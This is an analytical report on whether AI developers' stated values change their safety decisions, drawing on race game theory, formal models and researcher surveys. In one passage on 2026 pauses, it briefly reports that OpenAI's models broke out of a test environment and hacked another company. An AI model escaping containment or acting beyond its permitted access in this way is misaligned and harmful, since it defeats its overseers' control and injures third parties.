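# Do the values of AI developers change their safety choices?

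## What counts as a motive, a safety choice and an effect

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Nearly all of them say they work for the benefit of humanity. They also compete for customers, researchers and investment, and a company that pauses to make a system safer may fall behind one that does not. AI governance researchers therefore ask whether, and how much, developers' good intentions change decisions that competition would otherwise determine.

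Anthropic made one such decision in November 2026, when it delayed the start of pretraining for its next Claude model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to better secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

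While Anthropic waited, its rivals were free to go on training. Anthropic may have waited because the people who run it care what happens to everyone else, but a company that cared only about its profits might have waited too, since stolen weights are a commercial loss as well as a public danger. The same doubt applies to most decisions labs make about what to train, test, delay, release or withhold. It matters even more for the hope that shared values could keep many competing labs on the same course.

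### Three kinds of motive

A collective-minded motive is a reason to act based on what is good for everyone affected, or for a group one identifies with, and not only on one's own gain. The term covers three things that can diverge in practice.

The broadest motive is concern for everyone affected. It gives an engineer who learns that a model could help someone build a weapon a reason to hold the model back, even if the victims would be strangers and her employer would never pay for the harm. Anthropic's page about the company, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, lists "act for the global good" as the first of seven values.

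Identification with a group is a narrower motive. The group may be a profession with its own standards, a company, or a movement such as the one that formed around AI safety. Anthropic appeals to this motive in the last of its seven values, "Put the mission first", which describes a shared purpose that lets staff act together and settles decisions. Group loyalty does not reliably favour caution, because someone devoted to a company she thinks unusually responsible has reason both to make it careful and to help it beat its competitors.

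A shared promise is a different kind of motive, because developers act on it because they agreed to. People may keep a promise even after they come to doubt its benefits, and they may drop it once others break theirs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a promise like this in 2018. It said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, cite the promise as a response to the danger of racing. OpenAI made the promise alone, so it is a less complete example than a pledge that several labs make to one another, which each lab can hold the others to.

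### The choices and the companies

A safety-relevant choice is a decision about training, testing, safeguards, disclosure, customers or release that changes how much harm an AI system may do. Examples include whether to start a training run, how tightly to guard the resulting model, which dangers to test for and for how long, what the model should refuse to do, what to tell the public about failures, which customers to turn away, and whether to release the model. Askell and colleagues count a willingness to abandon a project or delay a release as part of responsible development. They also point to the income a company gives up by declining to build a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

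Five American-owned labs come up most often in debates about these choices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to its *Finding humour in AI*. Meta wants to build "personal superintelligence for everyone", its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter covered in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Elon Musk founded xAI in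 2023 to make what he called a "truth seeking" AI. When he announced its merger with SpaceX in February 2026, he wrote of a mission "to understand the Universe", Fortune (2026) reported. Chinese developers are close behind; Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months.

These statements are weak evidence of motive because companies can easily write and change them. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. The statements can also leave out an obvious commercial interest. Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026 runs to 6,542 words and uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times. It never mentions advertising, although Meta had just earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising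 once*. These examples don't prove the stated aims insincere, since a company can want to benefit everyone and also want the revenue.

Knowing that a lab's leaders sincerely care about humanity isn't enough to predict what they will do, because that also depends on which danger they fear most. Anthropic and Meta both appealed to the good of everyone but made different choices about releasing model weights. Anthropic delayed a training run partly to keep its weights from getting out. Three months earlier, Meta had published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download, and Zuckerberg defended open release as a safeguard against a few institutions holding too much power.

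### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, staff, influence or position from moving more slowly than rivals. Askell and colleagues describe how it could weaken safety work. Careful development takes time and money, and the first company to market may win scarce chips, data and researchers, as well as customers who find it troublesome to switch. If one lab cuts its testing to move faster, its chance of finishing first rises and everyone else's falls, so the others have a reason to cut their testing too. If they do, the labs end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems.

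The argument holds only if being first brings a large advantage, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think that they often do better. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make dangerous drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

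Two ideas from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, help show what a motive would have to do here. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation to neither cooperating. For example, two labs might each be deciding whether to spend another three months on testing. A lab that skips the tests gets to market first if its rival tests, and avoids falling behind if its rival skips them too. Both labs therefore skip the tests, though each would have preferred that both had tested.

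In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it is sure the other will, and not to cooperate otherwise. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them could catch a rabbit alone. The two labs would be in a stag hunt if both feared the consequences of an untested system so much that neither wanted to gain a lead by skipping the tests. Each would then test if it trusted the other to do the same.

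Writers disagree about which of the two describes AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once disaster is likely enough, or bad enough compared with the prize for winning. Katzke and Futerman (2024) take a similar view of competition between states to build superintelligence, which they call a "trust dilemma". The answer depends largely on how dangerous the competitors themselves think the technology is, and formal race models make this relationship precise.

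Values have to do different things depending on whether labs face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance about the rival doesn't help, because the lab would still gain by defecting. Either its concern for others must be strong enough to change what it wants, or an outside penalty must change what it gains. In a stag hunt, the lab already wants to cooperate if others will, so a motive helps mainly when rivals can see it and believe in it. This is part of why Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt the easier problem, since whatever would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They add that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a lab that cheats today may face retaliation tomorrow.

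### Where self-interest and the common interest part

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum placed these situations in a wider scheme in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a review of research on collective action, the study of outcomes that depend on many people with different interests. They mainly distinguish cases where individual and collective interests mostly agree from cases where they conflict. Agreement on a common technical platform belongs to the first group, because everybody gains from having one and the difficulty is choosing which. The prisoner's dilemma and adversarial competition over AI belong to the second, according to a summary of the same title from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the institute behind the review. A race can fall into either group. It may simply bring useful systems sooner, but it becomes dangerous when a developer's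 interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safety.

De Neufville and Baum sort the remedies into three types: government regulation, private markets, and community self-organisation, in which the people concerned set and keep their own rules. They expect no single type to deal with every problem and favour a mixture. Collective-minded motives matter most directly in self-organisation, where no state or customer compels anyone. These motives can also act through regulation and markets, as when a lab's leaders lobby for a law that would bind their own company, or when buyers refuse a product they think reckless.

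A developer's motives make little difference to a safety choice when its commercial interests favor the same choice. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its clients' records, so a lab with no interest in anyone's welfare would still try to prevent leaks. Anthropic makes a similar claim when it calls safety a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees". If that is right, much of its caution is good business and so reveals little about its values.

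Motives matter most in the conflict cases, which seem to be common in AI. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why the ordinary commercial incentives for safety may be weak. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people it could harm never bought it, and some are not yet born. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter the worst harms. The lab is then restrained only by regulation, if there is any, and by whatever the people inside it care about. Askell and colleagues think that concern for others rarely pushes against responsible development, but the example of group loyalty suggests that this is too hopeful.

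### When a motive has made a difference

A motive has changed a choice only if the lab would otherwise have chosen differently. If fear of a lawsuit would have stopped a release anyway, the managers' sincere concern for the public did not change the outcome. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done with other motives, so showing that a motive mattered requires ruling out other explanations for the same decision, five of which recur.

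| Rival explanation | How it could produce the same caution | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A lab that looks responsible gains trust from customers and the press | The lab kept the decision quiet, or looked worse for it |
| Liability | Caution avoids lawsuits and compensation | The likely victims could not sue, or the harm was too diffuse to trace |
| Fear of regulation | Voluntary restraint may persuade lawmakers to leave the industry alone | The lab also sought binding rules that would cost it money |
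| Recruitment advantage | Researchers who worry about safety prefer a careful employer | The decision did nothing for hiring, or drove staff away |
| Commercial timing | The product was late, or the lab needed time to catch up | The product was ready and a rival stood to gain from the wait |

Several decisions in 2026 fit more than one of these explanations. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), by Berkowitz, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The same question applies to OpenAI's two-week pause in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment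 and hacked another company. Almost any firm would have had selfish reasons to stop after that. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of concern for others, since by Amodei's account no incident forced it and rivals were close behind. But Amodei announced the delay publicly himself, and better security also protects Anthropic's property. On those facts alone, concern for others is a plausible but unproven cause.

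Recruitment needs more care than the other four. A careful reputation attracts researchers only because they care about safety. A chief executive who delays a model purely to keep those researchers acts from self-interest, but would not have delayed it if they had been indifferent to safety. The researchers' motive changed the choice, through the executive's worry about losing them. So the test has to specify whose motive is in question, because an explanation that rules out altruism among a company's leaders may still depend on altruism among its staff.

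A lab can change its safety choices without making the public safer. Unilateral restraint means that one lab slows, delays or withholds something while its rivals do not, and a less careful rival may then release a similar system. Mutual restraint means that all the relevant labs hold back together. A motive strong enough to produce unilateral restraint can be far from enough to produce mutual restraint, which also depends on companies whose leaders may not share that motive and have little reason to trust those who do.

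## How concern for others changes the incentives in a race

A lab deciding whether to hold back has to weigh what it could win, what could go wrong and what its rivals will do. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races that quantify these considerations. Researchers can use these models to calculate how much a given level of concern for others would change a lab's best choice. In some situations, even strong concern would not change that choice.

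### A race between two labs

One of the simplest models appears in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get zero. A side that builds alone wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. A winner that keeps control of its system gains an amount W by taking it from the loser, who loses W. But with probability q the winner loses control, and the catastrophe that follows costs each side D. One lab's expected payoffs are then:

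| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| The lab builds | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

When both labs build, W drops out because each is as likely to gain it as to lose it.

Suppose that the rival holds back. The lab gets zero if it does the same and (1 − q)W − qD if it builds, so it prefers to hold back when qD is greater than (1 − q)W. Rearranging gives a threshold for the risk:

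q > W / (W + D)

Above this threshold, neither lab gains by breaking mutual restraint, so restraint is stable and the race is a stag hunt. Below it, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

A lot therefore depends on the ratio of D to W. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, that holds only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Most people would think extinction far worse than that, but a reader of the post pointed out that winning may mean more to the people in charge. Someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death has a very large W. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance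 of disaster at 10% or more. At 10%, their race would be a stag hunt only if they also feared catastrophe about nine times as much as they wanted to win.

### Adding concern for the rival

The labs in this model care only about their own payoffs. To illustrate what changes if they also care about each other, this report extends the model so that each lab values its own payoff plus a fraction, a, of its rival's. A selfish lab has an a of 0, and a lab that values its rival's payoff as much as its own has an a of 1.

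A lab that builds alone leaves its rival with −(1 − q)W − qD. Adding a times that amount to the builder's own payoff gives:

(1 − a)(1 − q)W − (1 + a)qD

Concern for the rival affects both halves of this expression. The prize shrinks, because the lab now minds taking W from someone else. The catastrophe grows, because the lab counts its rival's loss along with its own. Mutual restraint is stable when the whole expression is negative, so the threshold becomes:

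q > (1 − a)W / ((1 − a)W + (1 + a)D)

With D = 9W and a = 0.5, the threshold falls from 10% to about 3.6%. For example, suppose W is 10, D is 90 and the risk is 5%. A selfish lab expects to gain 5 by building while its rival holds back. A lab with a = 0.5 values the same move at −2, so it holds back too.

Concern for people outside the race makes a catastrophe count for more without changing the value of the prize. If this concern doubled D from 9W to 18W, the threshold for an otherwise selfish lab would fall from 10% to about 5.3%.

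A lab may also dislike its rival, which amounts to a negative a. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman included this possibility in an early and much-cited 2016 race model and called it enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises enmity as a scale from 0 to 1 that compares a rival's victory with a disaster. At 0, a firm is as happy for its rival to win as to win itself, so it has no reason to cut safety to win. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

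Both labs will hold back only if each cares enough about the other. If the risk is 5% and only one lab has an a of 0.5, the selfish lab will build no matter what the other does. The caring lab can predict this, so its own willingness to cooperate makes no difference. The threshold also depends on how much the loser suffers. If losing did the rival no harm, an a of 0.5 would lower the threshold only to about 6.9%, because the winner would have less harm to care about.

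### When the rival builds anyway

Now suppose the lab expects its rival to build. In the original model, holding back leaves the lab (1 − q)W worse off than building. Concern for the rival shrinks this difference to (1 − a)(1 − q)W, but the lab still prefers to build whenever a is below 1. It is indifferent only if it values its rival's payoff as much as its own (a = 1).

Concern for the public doesn't help in this case either, because the catastrophe is equally likely whether one lab builds or two. D therefore cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a race where each side fears that the other will get there first: the shared cost of catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when they move. Leaders who care a great deal about humanity may therefore build for the same reason as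 leaders who don't, because they believe that stopping would let someone else win without saving anyone.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A comment under the LessWrong post does not make this assumption. If the loser's system could also escape control, holding back would remove one source of danger, and if the risk were high enough, each side would prefer to pause regardless of what the other did. A second builder might also raise the risk by making the race closer and leaving less time for tests.

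To include this, let the risk be q1 with one builder and q2 with two. Holding back against a builder now pays when:

(q2 − q1)D(1 + a) > (1 − q1)W(1 − a)

If D = 9W and a single builder creates a 10% risk, a selfish lab holds back only if joining the race would add more than 10 percentage points to that risk. A lab with a = 0.5 holds back only if joining would add more than about 3.3 points.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (a) | Risk above which mutual restraint is stable | Added risk needed to hold back against a builder |
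|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 30 points |
| 0 | 10% | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 3.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |

All these figures assume D = 9W, and those in the last column also assume q1 = 10%.

Concern for others can justify a lab's decision to hold back even when a rival is determined to race, provided the lab believes that its own participation makes matters worse. Many labs may not believe this, because a company that considers itself unusually careful may expect to add very little risk, or even to reduce it by winning in place of a more careless company.

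### Why the least cautious lab sets the level

Labs choose whether to build a system and how much to restrict and test it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies a race in which several players choose at the same time how tightly to restrict their systems. Looser restrictions make a system stronger and give its maker a better chance of winning, but beyond some unknown level of looseness, the system causes a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest system that anyone builds. Players can differ in how much they value winning relative to avoiding catastrophe.

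Polborn proved that in any stable outcome where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear disaster more than others. A lab with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them to the rival's level without adding any risk, because the rival's system already determines the danger to everybody. Loosening also improves the lab's chance of winning, so it has a reason to continue until it matches its rival. Whether the group can stay at a given level then depends entirely on the player who most wants to win, because that player is the most tempted to loosen further.

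There can be several such levels, and having no restrictions at all is always one of them, because nobody can reduce the danger alone once everyone else is reckless. The safest stable level depends on how much a stronger system improves its maker's odds of winning. In Polborn's worked example, the player keenest to win values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. For two players, the formula puts the risk at about 7% when a system that is 10% stronger improves its maker's odds by a third. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by about seventeen, the risk rises to about 42%, even though the players value winning no more than before.

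This is discouraging for a lab with better motives than its rivals. Halving the value that the less eager of two labs places on winning does not change the safest stable level. In the milder version of the example, doing the same for the more eager lab would cut the risk from about 7% to 3.5%. By this reasoning, people who want motives to make AI safer should worry less about how conscientious the best lab is and more about how much the most reckless one wants to win.

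A lab that places no value on winning is an exception. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who had to consider whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. He later accepted going ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. Someone with Compton's first view gains nothing by lowering safety to match a less careful rival. Polborn's equations imply that if there were only two labs, and the one that wanted to win knew the other held this view, it could win with a much safer system because it would have no one to outdo. A third lab that also wanted to win would restart the race.

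Polborn's result also depends on loosening restrictions costing nothing. That is roughly true of dropping a safeguard but plainly false of an expensive training run. Polborn notes that when the dangerous activity is costly, players who value winning much less may choose to do less of it. Real labs also don't match one another on everything. Meta and Anthropic, for example, have made different choices about model weights. The argument is most convincing for safeguards that cost little to remove, that make a product noticeably weaker, and that rivals have already abandoned.

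### Speed, safety and the value of delay

Safety also competes with speed for money, chips and staff. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Polborn's earlier model had the opposite result. Two players were usually the worst case, because loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to beat a larger field. Conclusions about competition can therefore depend heavily on what firms adjust to get ahead.

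Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, each one races even though it expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This makes it hard to infer motives from behaviour, because an executive who warns about extinction while spending billions on AI may be sincere.

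The motives of executives who ask for regulation are just as hard to judge. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that a firm can want common rules for selfish reasons, because they relieve it of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. A lab's support for a binding law is better evidence of its motives if the law would burden it more than its rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the selfish reasons for racing and estimates their size in an illustrative scenario. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Slower progress gives safety research more time, so an extra month of delay usually reduces the danger, and each lab decides whether the reduction is worth the wait. Gan measures the danger as the total hazard over the whole period, where 1% means about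 a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe.

If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25%. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3%. Of that threshold, 0.25 points come from the ordinary preference for earlier rewards, 0.5 points from each lab ignoring the harm its speed does to the other two, and the remaining 7.5 from the fact that a lab that slows down is more likely to lose the commercial prize. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

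Collective-minded labs would take more of the harm into account and care less about taking the prize from one another. If each of the three labs gave its rivals' payoffs half the weight of its own, Gan's equations imply that they would demand about 2.25% instead of 8.3%. Gan calculates a 33% chance of catastrophe when labs demand slightly more, 2.75%. Concern of this strength would therefore cut the risk by more than half but still leave it several times higher than a common rule would.

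Concern for others could do much less if only one of three labs has it. Gan found that when a single lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and small acts of restraint can even make them speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A well-known concern for safety might make such a commitment believable, but only if rivals expect it to survive the loss of customers and revenue.

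### When rivals can respond to each other

In practice, labs revise their plans continually and can partly see what the others are doing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models a single decision and then repeats it. The model concerns two countries, but its logic also applies to companies. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

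A country that keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the reward for being first and B the reward for being second. If this gain is greater than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game similar to a stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning, accelerating raises the expected reward by 16, so joint caution is stable only if the shared cost is above 16. If each country gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own, joint caution is stable when the shared cost is above about 5.3.

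When countries face the decision repeatedly, the threat of permanent retaliation can help sustain caution. Abraham and colleagues found that this works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both sides do well from ordinary AI products in the meantime. It works badly if AGI seems close, because a country that wins in the next round doesn't have to fear retaliation. The same problem could weaken cooperation between labs just as their systems become most dangerous.

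*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms can either race or pace themselves by limiting capability growth so that safety can keep up. Of these two patterns, only racing is stable at low risk, both are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. The firms in the model care only about profits, but Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the losses to society.

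In one example from the intermediate case, the leading firm considers slowing down until a rival that never slows has caught up. Slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing on is worth 0.3448. Even mild concern for the public might outweigh that difference of about 1.5%. When the risk is high, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races. This differs from the simple two-lab model because the leader alone determines how far AI has outrun safety, so its pause reduces the danger for a time.

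Firms also have to be able to see each other's motives. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), opens with remarks that Hassabis and Amodei made in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms facing high risk each want to stop if and only if the other stops, but each suspects that its rival may be the kind of firm that never stops, whatever the danger.

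If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster, even when both would have been willing to stop. At moderate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. A lab's private good intentions do not reassure its rival, and they may not determine the lab's own behaviour if it distrusts that rival.

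More transparency usually helps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a long delay between building a model and deploying it makes pacing harder when risk is intermediate, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival reacts. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

### What makes cooperation easier

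Askell and colleagues identified five things that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it expects others to cooperate (high trust), everyone gains a lot if all cooperate (shared upside), it loses little if it is the only one to cooperate (low exposure), it gains little by exploiting others' cooperation (low advantage), and everyone suffers if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

In the two-lab model, concern for the rival changes how a lab values three outcomes. Beating a careful rival is less attractive because the lab minds the rival's loss, and being beaten hurts less because the lab takes some satisfaction in the rival's success. A catastrophe after both have built seems worse because the lab counts the damage to both. As a result, the lab needs less trust in its rival to hold back. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and D = 9W, a selfish lab should hold back if it thinks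 its rival is at least 44% likely to do so, but a lab with a = 0.5 should hold back if it thinks the likelihood is at least 15%.

Askell and colleagues point out that trust between companies can grow or collapse through feedback, because visibly trusting another company gives it a reason to trust in return, and visibly losing trust has the opposite effect. Companies can start building trust without anyone becoming more altruistic. They can give evidence of their intentions and open their work to oversight. Joint research on safety problems can also help, as can correcting the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.

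Other conditions make cooperation harder even among well-meaning labs. When the leaders are close together, a small betrayal can decide who comes first, so each has more to gain from cheating and more reason to expect it from the others. Cooperation is also harder when labs disagree about the danger. A lab that thinks the risk is low sees little harm in pressing ahead, and more worried labs know this, so they have less reason to expect it to cooperate.

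### What the models assume about motives

Most of these models leave out concern for others. Askell and colleagues do not find it plausible that companies are driven only by profit, but they assume it to show how bad the incentives could be in the worst case. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because executives who learn to expect only self-interest from their competitors will trust them less and have more reason to race.

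Fudenberg and Koh showed that two purely selfish firms can pace themselves when the danger is great enough. If real labs did the same, their restraint would be weak evidence that they cared about anyone else. It would be better evidence if selfish labs would race at the same level of risk, but nobody knows the risk, or the labs' own estimates of it, precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

A weight such as *a* can represent only the kind of concern that trades other people's losses against one's own gains. It can describe an executive who weighs consequences, but not an engineer who refuses to build something because she thinks it wrong, or a company that keeps a promise when it no longer benefits from doing so. Such an engineer or company might hold back even if a rival builds anyway, whereas every lab with an *a* below 1 would build too. Using a single weight also treats a company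 as one person, though its investors, managers and researchers may want different things.

Some models don't assume that developers calculate deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of developers who either always follow safety precautions or always ignore them, and the more successful approach tends to spread. Unsafe behaviour was much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. In the model, a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk, so developers can behave safely without caring about anyone else. The results might apply to faulty commercial products, but we can infer little from them about a catastrophe that would also harm careful labs.

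Most of the models also assume that the players agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same beliefs about risks and rewards, and the two-lab model uses the same value of q whichever lab wins. If a lab thinks its rival's system would be more dangerous than its own, the model would need two values of q, and concern for humanity could then be a reason for that lab to build faster.

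None of the numbers for motives comes from observing labs. Nobody has measured how much a chief executive values a rival's welfare or how W compares with D to that person, and only experiments or real decisions could show whether people act on such weights at all. Gan's detailed breakdown also rests on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, and then set the strength of the contest at whatever value would make labs choose that share. If some labs race because they believe the world will be safer if they win, Gan has counted that belief as a desire for the commercial prize.

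## What developers say they value and how people act when tested

Formal models can show how much concern for others it would take to change a lab's safety choices, but not how much concern real people have. Surveys provide some evidence, because AI researchers can report what they value and what they would refuse to do. Experiments provide better evidence of how people act when they bear the consequences of their choices, though few participants are AI researchers.

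### What researchers said in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people they contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so the results are a weaker guide to opinion inside companies.

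Of these researchers, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did at the time. The survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone could support all of that without thinking about the public, since a system that doesn't do what its operator intends is also a bad product. The survey's question about sharing research is closer to a real safety choice. Although 84% said AI researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority (59%) also wanted institutions to discuss the possible harms of a piece of research before publishing it.

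The survey also covered military work. Among those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human approving each strike, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them. Only 20% were strongly opposed to work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% to work on military logistics.

Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed each kind of work what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Those who said they would resign or threaten to made up 31% of everyone asked about the weapons, and those who said they would speak out in the media or online made up 25%.

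If a third of a lab's researchers really would leave over a decision, managers would have to take the researchers' views seriously, whatever the managers' own values were. But the 31% combines people who would resign with people who would only threaten to, and threatening is much easier. Autonomous weapons are also an unusually clear case. Researchers who would quit over a weapon might stay if their employer cut a month of safety tests, especially if they could not tell how much the tests mattered.

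### What has changed since

Support for safety research grew in the late 2010s and early 2020s and then levelled off. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and found that 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. Zhang and colleagues also found a rise, but they had changed the definition of safety used in 2016, so the new wording could explain part of it. Grace and colleagues kept the older definition and still found a large rise, nearly all of it before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

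Respondents can want society to do more safety research without giving anything up. Grace and colleagues asked a harder question, which was what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes competitive pressure.

Even on those terms, only 35% preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower. Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 39% wanted faster progress. Competition therefore can't be the only obstacle to mutual restraint. Many researchers may care about everyone's future and believe faster progress would improve it.

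Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the same researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%. In the simple two-lab race with a 5% risk, mutual restraint is stable only if a selfish lab considers catastrophe more than 19 times as bad as winning is good, so a person can take extinction seriously and still prefer to race.

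Concern about a problem also did not necessarily make researchers want to work on it. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

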